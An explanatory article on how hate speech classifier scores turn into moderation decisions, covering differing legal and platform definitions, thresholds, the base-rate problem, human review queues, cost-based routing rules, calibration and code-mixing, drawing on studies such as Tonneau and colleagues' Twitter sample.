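# From hate speech detection to moderation decisions: who acts on a classifier's output, and why much of it is never acted on

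## What happens between a hate speech score and a moderation decision?

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a set of rules and deciding what to do about posts that break them. Large platforms have too many posts for people to read them all. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, collected one day's public posts on Twitter (now X) in September 2022, a total of 375 million. Software therefore sorts posts first, and people review some of those it flags.

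Most large platforms prohibit hate speech, which is content that attacks people, or incites violence against them, because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Laws and platforms word the definition differently. The software that looks for hate speech is a classifier, a model that assigns each post to a category such as hateful or not hateful. It usually bases the category on a score, which is higher for posts the model rates as more likely to be hateful.

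A hate speech score is an estimate about a post and doesn't remove it. A moderation decision applies a rule to the post. That decision costs money, and whoever is responsible for it may have to defend it. According to *How enforcement technology works* (2022) by Meta, which runs Facebook, Instagram and Threads, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. A person chose the score above which posts come down, and other people wrote the rule behind it, though the removal is commonly attributed to "the algorithm".

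### One post under a statute, a policy and a dataset

The post "how do you give a loan to someone who can be deported at will?" comes from Implicit Hate Speech, a research dataset of Twitter posts that focuses on hate without slurs or open threats. The dataset's annotators labelled the post hateful.

In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues had law students judge the loan post and 487 others against eleven definitions: two sections of the Canadian Criminal Code, the human rights codes of four Canadian provinces and territories, and the hateful-conduct policies of Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Meta and TikTok as of December 2022. At least three students judged each post, and the majority decided its label. They found no hate speech in the loan post. Luo and colleagues explain that its writer is discriminating against immigrants, whereas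 hate speech in law means directly insulting, dehumanising or humiliating people over a protected attribute, for example by comparing them to insects.

Criminal statutes set the highest threshold. The two Canadian sections cover advocating genocide and publicly inciting hatred in a way likely to lead to a breach of the peace. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Section 130* gives an older English translation of Germany's equivalent. It covers anyone who incites hatred against part of the population "in a manner capable of disturbing the public peace", with a penalty of three months to five years in prison. A sour question about loans falls far short of that. In the United States, the First Amendment generally protects hate speech, so the issue of criminality would hardly arise.

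A platform policy comes closer to prohibiting the post. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans calls for economic exclusion based on a protected characteristic, which includes denying people access to economic entitlements and arguably covers refusing them loans. But the policy sorts attacks into two tiers of severity and protects immigrants only against the first, which covers things like dehumanising comparisons, slurs and accusations of serious crime. Economic exclusion is in the second tier, so the post stays up unless a reviewer treats "someone who can be deported" as a stand-in for a national origin, a reading the policy leaves some room for. In the 2022 policies that Luo and colleagues compared, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube listed immigration status as a protected characteristic in its own right, while Twitter and Meta did not.

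Research definitions tend to be broader than either. Computer scientists often borrow the United Nations definition, which *HatePRISM* (2025) reports as covering any communication that uses pejorative or discriminatory language about people because of who they are. The loan post easily fits that definition. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), the source of a widely used dataset, counts language meant to insult or humiliate members of a group as hate speech, and explicitly does not limit the term to threats and incitement.

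The loan post is one of several such cases. Of 20 posts that Luo and colleagues drew from the same dataset, the original annotators labeled 9 hateful and the law students labeled none. Of 10 posts from a Reddit dataset, the annotators labeled 7 hateful and the students again labeled none. In a third dataset, the students labeled slightly more posts hateful than the annotators did, 10 of 20 compared with 8. These samples are tiny, and law students' judgments are not court rulings, but the differences in the first two datasets are too one-sided to attribute to chance.

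Part of the problem is that definitions of hate speech are reused outside the settings they were written for. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti et al., 2024) gathered 493 definitions from laws, platform policies, research papers, dictionaries and Wikipedia, and found a good deal of borrowing. For instance, one dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets uses an academic definition that covers gender and sexual orientation, but the definitions the paper found for Syria, Jordan and Israel cover neither. Few researchers check for such mismatches. Of the 38 papers surveyed in *Demarked* (2024), 15% compared their definition with national regulation, and only three referred to the rules of a platform or other data source.

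Platforms also change their rules after a classifier has been trained. An earlier version of Meta's policy listed "I hate" and "I can't stand", said of a protected group, among the expressions it banned. The current text lists neither. A model trained on decisions made under the old wording will presumably keep giving such posts high scores until someone retrains it, because its scores accurately reflect the old policy rather than the current one.

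### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

A threshold is the score above which a platform takes a chosen action. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 posts a score between 0 and 1, and careful readers applying the platform's rule would call 10 of them hateful. The table shows what happens at two thresholds, using invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Threshold | Hateful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Hateful but missed | Harmless and left alone | Precision | Recall |
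|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 78 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 89 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. When the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the classifier flags eleven fewer harmless posts but misses four more hateful ones.

Both rows use the same classifier, and which row is better depends on what happens to a flagged post. If the platform deletes it automatically, the lower threshold leads to twelve wrongful deletions and eight rightful ones, which few platforms would want to defend. If the platform only sends it to a moderator, the moderator reads twenty posts and finds eight that break the rule, which is a reasonable use of their time.

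A score is not necessarily a probability. Depending on the model and on what people are posting, half of the posts that score 0.8 may be hateful, or nearly all of them. Real hate is also much rarer than the one post in ten in the example. Tonneau and colleagues put its prevalence, the share of posts that are hateful, at 0.29% of tweets. At that rate, about three in four batches of 100 posts would contain no hate at all, and high precision would be far harder to reach.

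A threshold also discards information. Strippel, Paasch-Colberg and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Perspectives of Hate Speech Research*, object that legislation and text-analysis software often divide speech into hate and no hate, when problematic speech has many gradations. A score preserves some of these gradations until someone applies a threshold. Academic studies seldom examine what happens after that. As *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out, they mostly report how well a model's labels match the annotators', while a platform has to choose between allowing, flagging, removing and reviewing content, with too few reviewers and with some mistakes more serious than others.

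### From posting to appeal

Suppose now that someone puts the loan post on Facebook.

A content policy team has already written the rule before a classifier scores a post. In *Hard Questions*, Silver (2018), then Facebook's vice-president of operations, explained that this team writes the rules in consultation with outside experts, a product team builds the AI tools, and thousands of reviewers enforce the rules where the tools fall short.

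The next step is detection. Meta's AI teams build general models that can process text or recognise what is in a photo, and its "integrity teams" turn these into narrower models, including the one that predicts hate speech. That model scores the loan post soon after it appears. Other software checks whether the post matches, or nearly matches, something Meta has already found to break the rules, in which case Meta can act without a new judgement. These checks are called proactive detection because they happen before any user complains. A user may also report the post, but a person won't necessarily review it, because Meta lets its technology settle some reports by itself, including by taking no action.

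Suppose the loan post scores 0.62. The enforcement system compares this score with thresholds set by engineers, for example 0.95 for automatic removal, 0.8 for demotion and 0.5 for human review. With these thresholds, the post goes to a human reviewer. If it had scored 0.45, the system would have taken no action and nobody at Meta would have known the post existed. Although engineers set the thresholds, choosing them is a policy decision about how many harmless posts the company will wrongly remove or demote to catch one more hateful one. Meta warns that technology that is "too aggressive" will remove millions of posts that break no rule.

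Platforms can do more than leave a post up or take it down. Meta sums up its own options as "remove, reduce and inform". *SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022), a review of 14 platforms' practices and more than 200 papers, separates hard moderation, which removes the post or the account, from soft moderation, which leaves the content up but adds a warning label or limits its reach. Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, can quarantine a whole forum, so that visitors see a warning page and must choose to continue. Some platforms count strikes against an account and temporarily lock the user out after a certain number. The people who write the policy also decide which of these actions a given offence deserves.

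The loan post now joins a review queue, the ordered list of posts waiting for a human decision. Using scores to set that order is called triage. Meta orders its queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast people are sharing it and how likely it is to break a rule. The loan post ranks low on all three counts: it threatens nobody, only, say, eleven people have seen it, and its score of 0.62 is middling. Posts that are worse or spreading faster keep arriving and going ahead of it, so it may wait a very long time. If no reviewer ever opens it, it stays up just as if a reviewer had approved it, though nobody made a decision about it. Whether reviewers reach such posts depends partly on how many reviewers the company pays for, which the operations department and whoever sets its budget decide.

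If its turn comes, the post goes to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge. Meta's *How review teams work* describes a separate queue for each reviewer and a process for sending hard cases to specialists in the operations and content policy teams. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Moderation* that platforms commonly pass this work to outside contractors, some of whose workers earn as little as 1.80 US dollars an hour. The reviewer makes the individual decision, but others set the rule, the queue and the available penalties. For the loan post, the reviewer has to apply Meta's two tiers rather than a personal opinion of the remark, and will probably leave it up. Meta then uses the decision as training data, so it has a small effect on the scores of similar later posts.

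Had the reviewer removed the post, its author would normally get a notice and a chance to appeal. An appeal asks for a second decision under the same rule. It can correct a misreading, but it cannot help someone whose real quarrel is with the rule, and it does nothing for the immigrant who saw the post, reported it and thinks it should have gone. (Some laws add duties of their own here.)

### Volunteers and paying customers

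On other platforms, different people carry out these steps. Reddit leaves much of the work to volunteer moderators, usually some of a forum's most active members, who can write and enforce local rules subject to the site-wide ones. The loan post might therefore be removed from one forum and left up in another under the same Reddit policy. Some sites have used a cruder mechanism that removes a post once enough users have flagged it, so users in effect set the threshold for removal.

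A newspaper with a comment section, or a small app, may have no classifier of its own and buy one as a service. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI have all offered such services. The customer sends in a text, gets back a score or a category, and must then decide what to do about it. Hartmann and colleagues tested five of these services and asked the providers for better guidance on setting thresholds, which suggests that many customers are choosing thresholds with little information.

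Human review costs far more than automated scoring. One of the services, from Microsoft, cost 40 cents per thousand requests, and two others were free. Tonneau and colleagues, in their estimate of moderation costs, paid human reviewers 20 dollars an hour before adjusting for local purchasing power. At that wage, 40 cents pays for 72 seconds of a reviewer's time, so scoring a thousand posts with Microsoft's service costs about as much as having a person decide on one or two.

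### How software came to go first

Facebook's reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported. Meta says much of this effort was wasted on material that was mild or clearly within the rules. According to Singhal and colleagues, platforms turned to automation because human review is slow and expensive, exposes companies to liability, and takes an emotional toll on reviewers.

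In *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection*, Schroepfer (2021), then Facebook's chief technology officer, reported that automated systems found 97% of the hate speech the company removed in the last three months of 2020 before any user flagged it, up from 80.5% in late 2019 and 24% in late 2017. By then Facebook (2020) said it aimed to "automate decisions when possible", and it was sending its reviewers the posts it judged most critical instead of whatever users had complained about.

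This percentage is the proactive rate, which is the share of the posts a platform acted on that it found before a user reported them. It is good evidence that machines had taken over the searching, but very little evidence of how much hate speech Facebook caught, because the calculation excludes hate speech that stayed up. A platform that removed 100 hateful posts, 97 of them found by software before any user report, and left 100,000 up would also report 97%.

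People have still made many of the harder decisions, but that is now changing. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* announced a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which more advanced systems take over wherever they consistently beat existing methods in tests. By June, the company wanted AI, mostly large language models, to handle more than 90% of review for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Under Meta's plan, people will still write the policies, test the models and make the final decision when a user appeals against the loss of an account.

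## Why can't a platform remove everything the classifier flags?

Hateful posts are so rare that a classifier can be right about nearly every post it scores and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. People also disagree about what hate speech is, but the problem would remain even if they agreed.

### A million posts

At the 0.29% prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, 1,000,000 posts would include 2,900 hateful ones and 997,100 harmless ones. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-flag rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless post in a hundred, would flag 2,320 of the hateful posts and 9,971 of the harmless ones. About 19% of the 12,291 flagged posts would be hateful.

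A platform that deleted everything this classifier flagged would remove more than four harmless posts for every hateful one, and would still leave 580 hateful posts up. Yet the classifier is right about 98.9% of the million posts. (A program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.7% of them, which is why accuracy is a poor guide here.)

The general formula is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-flag rate × (1 − prevalence))

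With recall and prevalence held at 80% and 0.29%, precision depends only on the false-flag rate:

| False-flag rate | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,855 | 2,320 | 4% |
| 1% | 9,971 | 2,320 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 997 | 2,320 | 70% |
| 0.026% | 259 | 2,320 | 90% |

To reach 90% precision, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 3,900.

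Precision depends just as much on how common hateful posts are. On a test set in which half the posts are hateful, the classifier with the 1% false-flag rate would have a precision of 98.8%. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.60% of French tweets and 0.11% of Portuguese tweets were hateful. With the same error rates in both languages, the classifier would have a precision of about 33% in French and 8% in Portuguese.

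The study's figures imply roughly 98 million original tweets that day in the eight languages it covered. At a 1% false-flag rate, removing every flagged post would have wrongly deleted nearly a million tweets.

A false-flag rate of 1% is also optimistic. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services by sending them more than five million queries drawn from four English test sets, balanced between hateful or toxic texts and harmless ones. Amazon's service had the best result, on a set of long comments called Civil Comments. It classified 92.2% of them correctly, missing 8.1% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagging 7.5% of the harmless ones. At those rates, the million posts above would produce 2,665 correct flags and 74,783 wrong ones, a precision of 3.4%.

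Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is, had a lower false-flag rate on the same comments (3.3%) and a recall of 79.1%, which works out to a precision of 6.5%. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of hate without slurs, its false-flag rate fell to 1.2%, but it missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences.

These conversions are rough because test sets for hate speech contain a lot of provocative material, whereas many posts on a platform are about everyday topics such as football or breakfast, which few classifiers would flag. The false-flag rate on real posts could therefore be well below the rate in the audit. Measuring it would require people to label a random sample of real posts.

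### An ordinary day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues built such a sample from their one-day snapshot of Twitter. They covered eight languages and, separately, four countries where people tweet mainly in English: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. For each of these twelve groups they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 weighted towards tweets that quickly attracted likes, replies or shares, for a total of 540,000 tweets.

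Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's hateful-conduct policy at the time. The majority decided the label, and the first author checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. The annotators' agreement was 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually call 0.50 moderate.

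The team then tested publicly available classifiers on the random samples, using up to five of the most downloaded hate speech models for each language, Perspective API, and GPT-5.1, a general-purpose OpenAI language model that newer models have since replaced.

They compared the classifiers by average precision, which measures how well a classifier's scores rank hateful posts above the rest. The posts are sorted from the highest score to the lowest. Each hateful post is then given the share of posts, up to and including that one, that are hateful, and average precision is the mean of those shares. If a list contains three hateful posts, in first, fourth and tenth place, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the prevalence of hateful posts, which here is around 0.003.

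The table gives the best result for each language, with the prevalence of hate and the annotators' agreement alongside.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Annotator agreement | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| German | 0.25% | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| English | 0.19% | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
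| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.65 | 0.02 |

All of these values are well above chance but far too low for automatic deletion. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. The exact values are uncertain because even 30,000 random tweets contain few hateful ones. The English figure is based on 58 hateful tweets and the Portuguese figure on 32.

English ranks only fifth, although researchers have built more hate speech datasets for it than for any other language. The ranking doesn't follow annotator agreement either. Turkish has the worst result even though its annotators agreed most, and Spanish has the second best even though its annotators agreed least. A simpler explanation for the Turkish result is that Perspective API, which had the highest average precision in all eight languages, does not officially support Turkish.

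Perspective API was also the best model in three of the four countries. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help customers move to a replacement.

GPT-5.1 returned a yes or no instead of a score, so it has no average precision. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. Some of its false flags may come from the wider definition of hate speech in its instructions, which included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as a common feature. The annotators were looking for direct attacks and incitement.

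Other language models also tend to flag too much. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that models judging single sentences often caught more than 85% of the harmful ones, but often fewer than 30% of the sentences they flagged were harmful. They frequently labelled 60 to 70% of sentences harmful in datasets where the true share was 10 to 40%.

### Why published results looked better

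Academic papers had reported much better results. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same day's tweets, measured the gap by running the same models on three kinds of material: 240,000 randomly sampled tweets, existing academic datasets, and HateCheck, a collection of short sentences that each test one known difficulty. Across all the models and languages, average precision was 0.87 on HateCheck, 0.40 on the academic datasets and 0.09 on the random tweets. For Perspective API in English, the figures were 0.95, 0.59 and 0.10.

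Part of that drop again comes from the base rate. Academic datasets contain a much higher share of hate than Twitter does, and average precision falls with prevalence even if the classifier distinguishes hateful posts from others equally well. So the drop exaggerates how much worse the models become at making that distinction on real tweets. But the full drop still matters to a platform, since it has to moderate at the real prevalence.

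The other part is a difference in whom the hate targets. In two-thirds of the languages and countries, hate aimed at political groups was much more common in the random tweets than in academic datasets. Models did better in languages where the targets in the academic datasets were closer to those on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance. Twelve data points are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a smaller dataset covering the groups targeted on Twitter would help more than another large one covering the usual targets.

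*HateDay* counted political hate, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech, which is partly why it found a higher prevalence, 0.7%. In 10 of the 12 samples, political hate was overrepresented among the posts that the models missed. Platform rules often don't protect political parties, so a platform would have left some of those posts up anyway.

### What the false flags contain

Many wrongly flagged posts are offensive but not hateful, meaning that they swear at or insult someone without attacking a protected group. *HateDay* gives the example "Stop spewing rubbish, fool." When Tonneau and colleagues examined the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores in each language, an average of 38% were of this kind. Offensive tweets share much of their vocabulary with hate speech and are far more common. *HateDay* found 2.5 times as many offensive tweets as hateful ones in French, and 19 times as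 many in Portuguese.

Even if a platform deleted only the posts with the very highest scores, many of them would be offensive rather than hateful. In the Arabic, English and Portuguese samples of *HateDay*, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones even among the highest-scoring tweets.

Quotation causes another group of errors. In one neutral tweet with a high score, the writer was asking who had used a hateful word: "was it the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'?" People who report or argue against hate speech often have to repeat some of it, so a classifier that reacts to the words will flag their posts too.

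Sometimes the text of a post isn't enough to tell whether it is hateful. *HateDay* gives the example of a reply that reads "illegal migrants, they say it themselves". Whether that is an attack depends on the tweet it answers, which neither the annotators nor the models had. Perspective API also scores each text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation, and reads only the first 501 characters (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). Platforms have the rest of the thread and the author's history, so their private models may do better on such posts than the public ones that researchers can test.

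In their audit of commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues looked for words that contributed to errors by masking words in misclassified sentences and recording how the score changed. Names of groups, such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim", were among the words that raised the score in harmless sentences that the services flagged. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score in hateful sentences that the services missed.

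The researchers also read a sample of 928 false flags and 1,086 misses. Among Microsoft's false flags, 27% were neutral sentences that contained a group's name and little else to explain the score, compared with 6% for Perspective API. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of each service's misses. A classifier that relies on group names will make both kinds of mistake, and these mistakes will affect some groups more than others.

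Some errors are disagreements about the right answer. Tonneau and colleagues grouped 423 hateful tweets by how many of the three annotators had originally labelled them hateful. All three had labelled 103 of the tweets hateful, but only one had for another 169, so the final label for those depended on later checks. Even a classifier that perfectly imitated one of these annotators would therefore have missed many of the hateful tweets in this test.

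The commercial audit had the same difficulty. When the auditors reread the services' supposed false flags, they judged that 13% of Perspective API's and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful after all. They also judged that 7 to 12% of each service's supposed misses contained no hate.

### Same sentence, different scores

Two platforms with the same rule can also get different answers about the same post because they buy different classifiers. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial English sentences. Two were dedicated moderation services, from OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Four were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The last was Perspective API.

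Each hateful sentence follows a template: "all" or "some", then one of 125 groups, then a hateful phrase, and sometimes a call to act on it. Changing only the group shows whether a system treats the same insult differently depending on its target. The set also includes positive and neutral sentences to test for false flags.

Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Scores were closest for sentences about sexual orientation, race and gender, which most definitions of hate speech cover. They differed most for sentences about groups defined by traits such as education or shared interests. Sentences attacking "woke people" averaged 0.943 on Mistral's service and 0.417 on OpenAI's.

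Differences in scores overstate how often moderation systems reach different decisions, because the systems don't score on a common scale. Fasching and Lelkes calculated that Mistral's service flags a sentence when its score passes about 0.63, while OpenAI's does so at about 0.40. A score of 0.943 from Mistral and a score of 0.417 from OpenAI would therefore both produce a flag. A platform that switched providers but kept its old threshold would flag too much or too little.

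The results for friendly sentences are harder to explain. For sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people", with slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. No reasonable choice of thresholds would reconcile those scores. Positive statements about "alt-right members" averaged 0.957 on Mistral's service and 0.000 on GPT-4o.

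The people who write a platform's policy should decide whether a slur in a compliment breaks the rules. If the policy doesn't cover this, the outcome will depend on which supplier the platform chooses. The study gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see what they would treat as hateful by default, so it can't show how much a written policy would reduce their disagreement. All the models it tested are also now old. Still, *xList-Hate* (2026), which also reviews later work, reports that language models often disagree markedly about the same content.

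A service's scores for the same text can also change over time. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* recounts that other researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the model without giving users a way to keep the old version. A platform with a fixed threshold would have started removing far fewer posts, although no one there had decided to.

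### What better models can and cannot fix

Some of these errors look fixable. A model that processes a sentence as a whole should be able to distinguish swearing from hate and identify quotations. A developer can also give it the rest of the conversation, train it on the groups that people attack, and include languages neglected in older systems.

Better thresholds would also help. On ToxiGen, Perspective API scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one 83% of the time but classified only 62% of sentences correctly, so its scores contained more information than the chosen threshold used.

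There is some evidence that stronger language models detect hate speech more accurately. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), a system using Claude had higher precision and recall in English and French than versions using Llama, Meta's family of open models. In Greek, though, both tended to flag too much. The result for GPT-5.1 on real tweets is a reason not to expect too much from general ability alone, although newer models may well have improved on it.

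A classifier has to cut its false flags almost fortyfold to raise its precision from 19% to 90% without losing recall. Most of the easy cases are gone before it gets there, and the false flags that remain are the rude, quoted and ambiguous posts that people also disagree about. A person who read the whole stream, wrongly flagged just one harmless post in a thousand and caught 80% of the hateful ones would reach a precision of only 70%.

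Reducing hate speech would make the target even harder to reach. If moderation or better user behavior halved its prevalence to 0.145%, the precision of the classifier in the example would fall from 19% to about 10%, even with the same error rates.

A moderation decision can also depend on information that isn't in the post, which no model can extract from it. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (2025) points out that platform policies often consider the author's intention, which is out of step with what detection models can do. The same few words may be a threat from a stranger or a joke between friends. More context improves a guess about intention, but it remains a guess. A better model also can't settle whether a compliment containing a slur is allowed, or whether "Greens are vermin" is hate speech or political speech. Someone has to decide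 these questions before a better model can apply the answers more consistently.

The flags can still help a platform decide what people should read first. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers too imprecise for automatic removal still rank hateful tweets near the top. In the million-post example, 19% of the flagged posts are hateful, compared with 0.29% of all posts. If a moderator reads the flagged posts and wrongly condemns 1% of the harmless ones, the platform deletes about 100 harmless posts instead of the 9,971 it would delete by removing everything flagged. The real number would probably be higher than 100, because the harmless posts that get flagged are the ones most easily mistaken for hate.

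## How are flagged posts divided between automatic action and human review?

A platform can remove a flagged post automatically, leave it up, or pay someone to read it. The best choice depends on how likely the post is to be hateful, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and how much a review costs.

### A rule for a single post

Let p be the probability that a post is hateful. Let c_FP be the cost of removing a harmless post (a false positive), and c_FN the cost of leaving up a hateful one (a false negative). Removal is a mistake only if the post is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving the post up is a mistake only if it is hateful, so the expected cost is p × c_FN. Removal is therefore cheaper when

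p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

If wrongly removing a post is as bad as leaving a hateful one up, the platform should remove any post that is more likely hateful than not. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad (c_FP = 4 and c_FN = 1), the probability threshold for removal rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

A reviewer who is never wrong adds a third option, with a fixed loss of 0.2 per post. Review has a lower expected loss than leaving the post up when p is above 0.2, and a lower expected loss than removal when 4 × (1 − p) is above 0.2, which means when p is below 0.95. The platform should therefore leave posts up when p is below 0.2, remove them when it is above 0.95, and send the rest to the reviewer.

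| Probability that the post is hateful | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.60 | 0.20 | Leave up |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.20 | Remove |

Treating a wrongful removal as exactly four times as bad as a wrongful omission is a judgment about free speech and safety that no measurement will confirm, and a company can change its judgment. Meta, for instance, lowered some thresholds during the war in Gaza and announced higher ones in 2025.

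Most platforms don't have enough reviewers to read everything in the middle band, so each review uses time that could have gone to another post. A platform can account for this by raising the review cost in the formula above the reviewer's wages, until the band contains only as many posts as its staff can read. At a review cost of 0.5, the band runs from 0.5 to 0.875. At 0.7, it runs from 0.7 to 0.825, and at 0.8 it disappears. If the loan post's score of 0.62 were a true probability, a reviewer would see the post at a review cost of 0.5, but at 0.7 it would stay up unread.

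A shortage of staff leads to more automatic removals and more posts left up. Posts with scores closest to 0.8 stay in the review queue because the software's decisions on them are most likely to do harm.

Reviewers' mistakes also narrow the band. Suppose the reviewer wrongly judges 5% of harmless posts to be hateful and misses 20% of hateful ones. With the same costs as before, this adds 0.2 to the expected cost of each review, and the band shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.9.

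The same arithmetic applies to demotion. Suppose demotion halves a post's audience. If it also halves the harm of each mistake, its expected harm is always midway between those of leaving the post up and removing it, so it is never the single least harmful option. It becomes useful if a wrongful demotion is less than half as bad as a wrongful removal. If the harm of a wrongful demotion is 1 instead of 2, and no reviewer is available, demotion is the least harmful option when the probability that the post breaks the rules is between about 0.67 and 0.86.

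According to *HateBuffer* (2025), which cites X's 2024 transparency report, X automatically handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech, while the vast majority required human moderators.

### When the score is not a probability

The rule needs a probability, but a classifier outputs a score. Scores are calibrated if they match how often posts are actually hateful, so that, for example, 90% of posts scoring 0.9 are hateful. Scores that are calibrated on one collection of posts can be badly wrong on another.

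Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on a test set in which half the posts are hateful. In that set, a post scoring 0.95 is 19 times as likely to be hateful as harmless. On Twitter, where about 0.29% of posts are hateful, harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by about 344 to 1. The odds that a post with the same score is hateful therefore fall to 19 to 344, a probability of about 5%. A platform that treated 0.95 as the actual probability would come close to deleting a post that should stay up under the rule. Even a score of 0.99 would mean a probability of only about 22%, barely enough to justify a review.

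A platform can correct a classifier's scores by having people label a random sample of real posts, then replacing each score with the share of posts at that score that were labeled hateful. This takes many labels because few posts are hateful. Mathematical corrections need less data, but the best one varies with the task. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested several on language models that screen chatbot conversations, and found that one method worked better for users' prompts and another for the chatbot's responses.

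Recalibrating a classifier usually doesn't change the order of posts ranked by score. A badly calibrated classifier may therefore be good enough to sort a review queue, even when its scores are a poor basis for automatic deletion.

Scores can also change with the way people write. Many bilingual people mix two languages in one sentence, which linguists call code-mixing. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* tested how code-mixing affects a post's route through a moderation system. The researchers used software to produce Tamil-English and Tamil versions of machine-generated English texts that people had labelled as hateful or not. They ran 3,017 texts in all three versions through a classifier trained on the English ones.

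The researchers chose the thresholds by limiting error rates, without weighting mistakes by how serious they were. The system could automatically allow at most 5% of hateful texts and automatically flag at most 10% of harmless ones. The researchers picked the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest texts to review while meeting both limits on a separate set of English texts. The system allowed texts scoring below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80, and sent the rest to reviewers. All three versions used the same thresholds.

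| Version | Sent to review | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Tamil-English | 29.7% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| Tamil | 63.7% | 6.0% | 0.9% |

Switching from English to Tamil-English changed the route of about 26.5% of the texts. For example, the system sent the English sentence "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim" to human review but automatically flagged the Tamil-English version.

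The system allowed less hate in the mixed versions, but that is an improvement only if reviewers read the texts it sent them. A team just large enough for the English texts could read fewer than half of the Tamil-English texts sent to review. The harmless Tamil-English texts in review would come from people who differ from other users only in how they write.

The researchers also tried sending a text to review whenever its English and mixed versions were routed differently. This cut the share of harmless mixed texts flagged to 4.6% and the share of hateful ones allowed to 0.3%, but it raised the review rate to 35.5%. It also requires an English version of every post, which a real platform would have to get by translation.

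These figures come from one language pair, and software wrote the mixed sentences. The figures also depend heavily on the classifier. With another model, MetaHateBERT, the share of harmless texts flagged rose from 2.9% in English to 43.6% in Tamil-English. A platform can't assume that thresholds tuned on English will work for bilingual users, and it would need to measure the effect on its own posts.

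### Which post a reviewer sees first

The cost rule treats all hateful posts as equally harmful, but Meta's queue also reflects severity and reach.

Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe how the company combined the two. In December 2021, about 15,000 reviewers handled more than two million items a day, or roughly 130 each. Meta estimated the value of taking down each item as

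value = (predicted future views + a constant) × severity

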